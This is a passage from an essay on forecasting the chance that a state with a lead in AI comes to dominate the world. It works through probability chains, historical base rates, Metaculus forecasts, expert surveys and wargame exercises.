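| Nuclear deterrence does not stop it | 20% | Weapons, sensors and crises since 1945 |
| Coalitions, sabotage and other resistance fail | 50% | The record of state systems, adjusted for modern conditions |

The product of these chances is 1.2%. If the leader is content to control the other states, the forecaster can remove the nuclear link, which raises the product to 6%, assuming the remaining chances stay the same.

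The record of state systems bears mainly on the last link, and a little on the third. A forecaster might put the chance that resistance fails at 25% on an optimistic reading of the history or 75% on a pessimistic one, which gives a final estimate of 0.6% to 1.8%. Uncertainty about the other links could easily change the estimate by more than this factor of three.

Long chains can also mislead. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while three give 12.5%, so splitting a question into more steps can lower the answer unless the forecaster raises the chance of each one. The steps also depend on one another. A country with a large enough lead to defeat nuclear deterrence would probably defeat coalitions too, and raising the last figure from 50% to 80% for that reason would raise the total to 1.9%. The chain may also leave out other routes to dominance. A country that outgrew the world economy, as Davidson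 describes, might gain control without making a deliberate bid for it.

### What forecasters have published

The nearest published forecast is *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. A singleton is a world with a single decision-making authority at the top, and the 59 forecasters put the chance at 33%. The estimate covers more than dominance by one state, because a singleton could also be a world government formed by treaty or an AI system that had escaped human control. The question had only three comments, so it is hard to know how people reached their answers, and it isn't due to resolve until 2050.

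Other questions on the site correspond to single steps in the chain. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, most of which assume that AGI does not cause human extinction. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) drew an estimate of 30% from 34 forecasters. Using that figure instead of the 20% in the table would raise the product from 1.2% to 1.8%, though the forecasters weren't asked to assume an American lead. A companion question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), drew an estimate of 6%. This matters because a company with its own military strength might not let a government use the company's lead.

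The forecast closest in method to reference class forecasting concerns who will control the leading AI. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy data on whether the government or private companies had led earlier innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb. Participants investigated the question, discussed it and made estimates. Their combined estimate was a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such an AI first appears in the United States by 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants' 90% intervals ran from 11% to 61% on average, so they were still very unsure after seeing the historical data.

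Metaculus users gave only an 11% chance that the group developing the first AGI would be part of a government project. The two questions differ in the technology, the country and what counts as government involvement, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. Either figure could also understate the chance that a government controls the leading AI, because a government might take over a private project after the breakthrough.

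Expert surveys measure opinion rather than how often something has happened. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses in spring 2026, mostly from North America. Of the respondents, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. The 46% is a share of respondents, not the probability of concentration, because someone who thought concentration barely more likely than not would count the same as someone who was certain. Concentration in two or three actors is also compatible with a balance between the United States and China. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

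*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, uses a more detailed method that draws on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. In the related exercises, 8 to 14 people play out an AI race over four hours. *AI 2027* reports that most of these exercises end with the development of superintelligence and a few escalate to a world war. The exercises can reveal moves that a forecaster has overlooked. But the share of games that end in dominance cannot be used as the probability of dominance in the real world, because the organisers choose the starting conditions and the players know what the game is about.

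80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks control by a small group among the world's most pressing problems and calls the probability high enough to be very concerning, but doesn't give a number. Experts consulted for it disagreed about whether the main danger was seizure of power, economic dominance or interference with people's ability to understand events. None of these publications estimates how likely a state with an AI lead of a given size is to dominate.

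### Should the record affect the number at all?

Some forecasters would leave the old systems out of their probability estimate and use them only to learn how bids for dominance succeed and fail. The discounted example gives them some support, because with a weight of 0.2 and a uniform prior, the interval from 11% to 94% excludes very little, and readers may remember only the 56%. Mechanisms seem easier to apply to modern cases. In 247 BC, Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to break up an alliance, and a modern government can watch for secret offers to its partners without knowing how often such bribery worked. The tournament result for scenario training also suggests that careful thinking about causes can improve a forecast.

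Defenders of base rates usually reply that people who reject them use unstated ones instead. Someone who gives dominance a 1% chance because such things never happen is using a reference class, probably the world since 1945. Someone who assumes that superior technology always wins may be thinking of Spain and the Aztecs. Writing the class down lets other people challenge it. Arguments about mechanisms also depend on unstated frequencies, since a warning that coalitions form too late is useful only if this happens fairly often.

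A forecaster can also use the record to test a forecast built from details, without replacing it. Roodman does this for economic growth in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He starts from the reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because populations will stop growing and more countries will reach the technological frontier. He tests that expectation against a model of world output since at least 10,000 BC. His task is easier in one respect, since output is a single quantity that economists can estimate across the whole period, whereas identifying hegemony depends on disputed labels.

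For AI dominance, the reply has most force on the last link of the chain, because the record contains real attempts to stop a leading state. Suppose a forecaster studies alliances, sabotage and supply chains and concludes that resistance has a 40% chance of failing, with about as much confidence as ten cases would justify. The forecaster then adds 40 past bids, half of them successful, at a weight of 0.2. They count as four successes and four failures, so the estimate becomes

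(4 + 4)/(10 + 8) ≈ 44%.

If the other invented figures stay the same, the chance of dominance rises from 0.96% to 1.07%. A forecaster can publish both numbers so that a reader who gives the old bids no weight can use the first.
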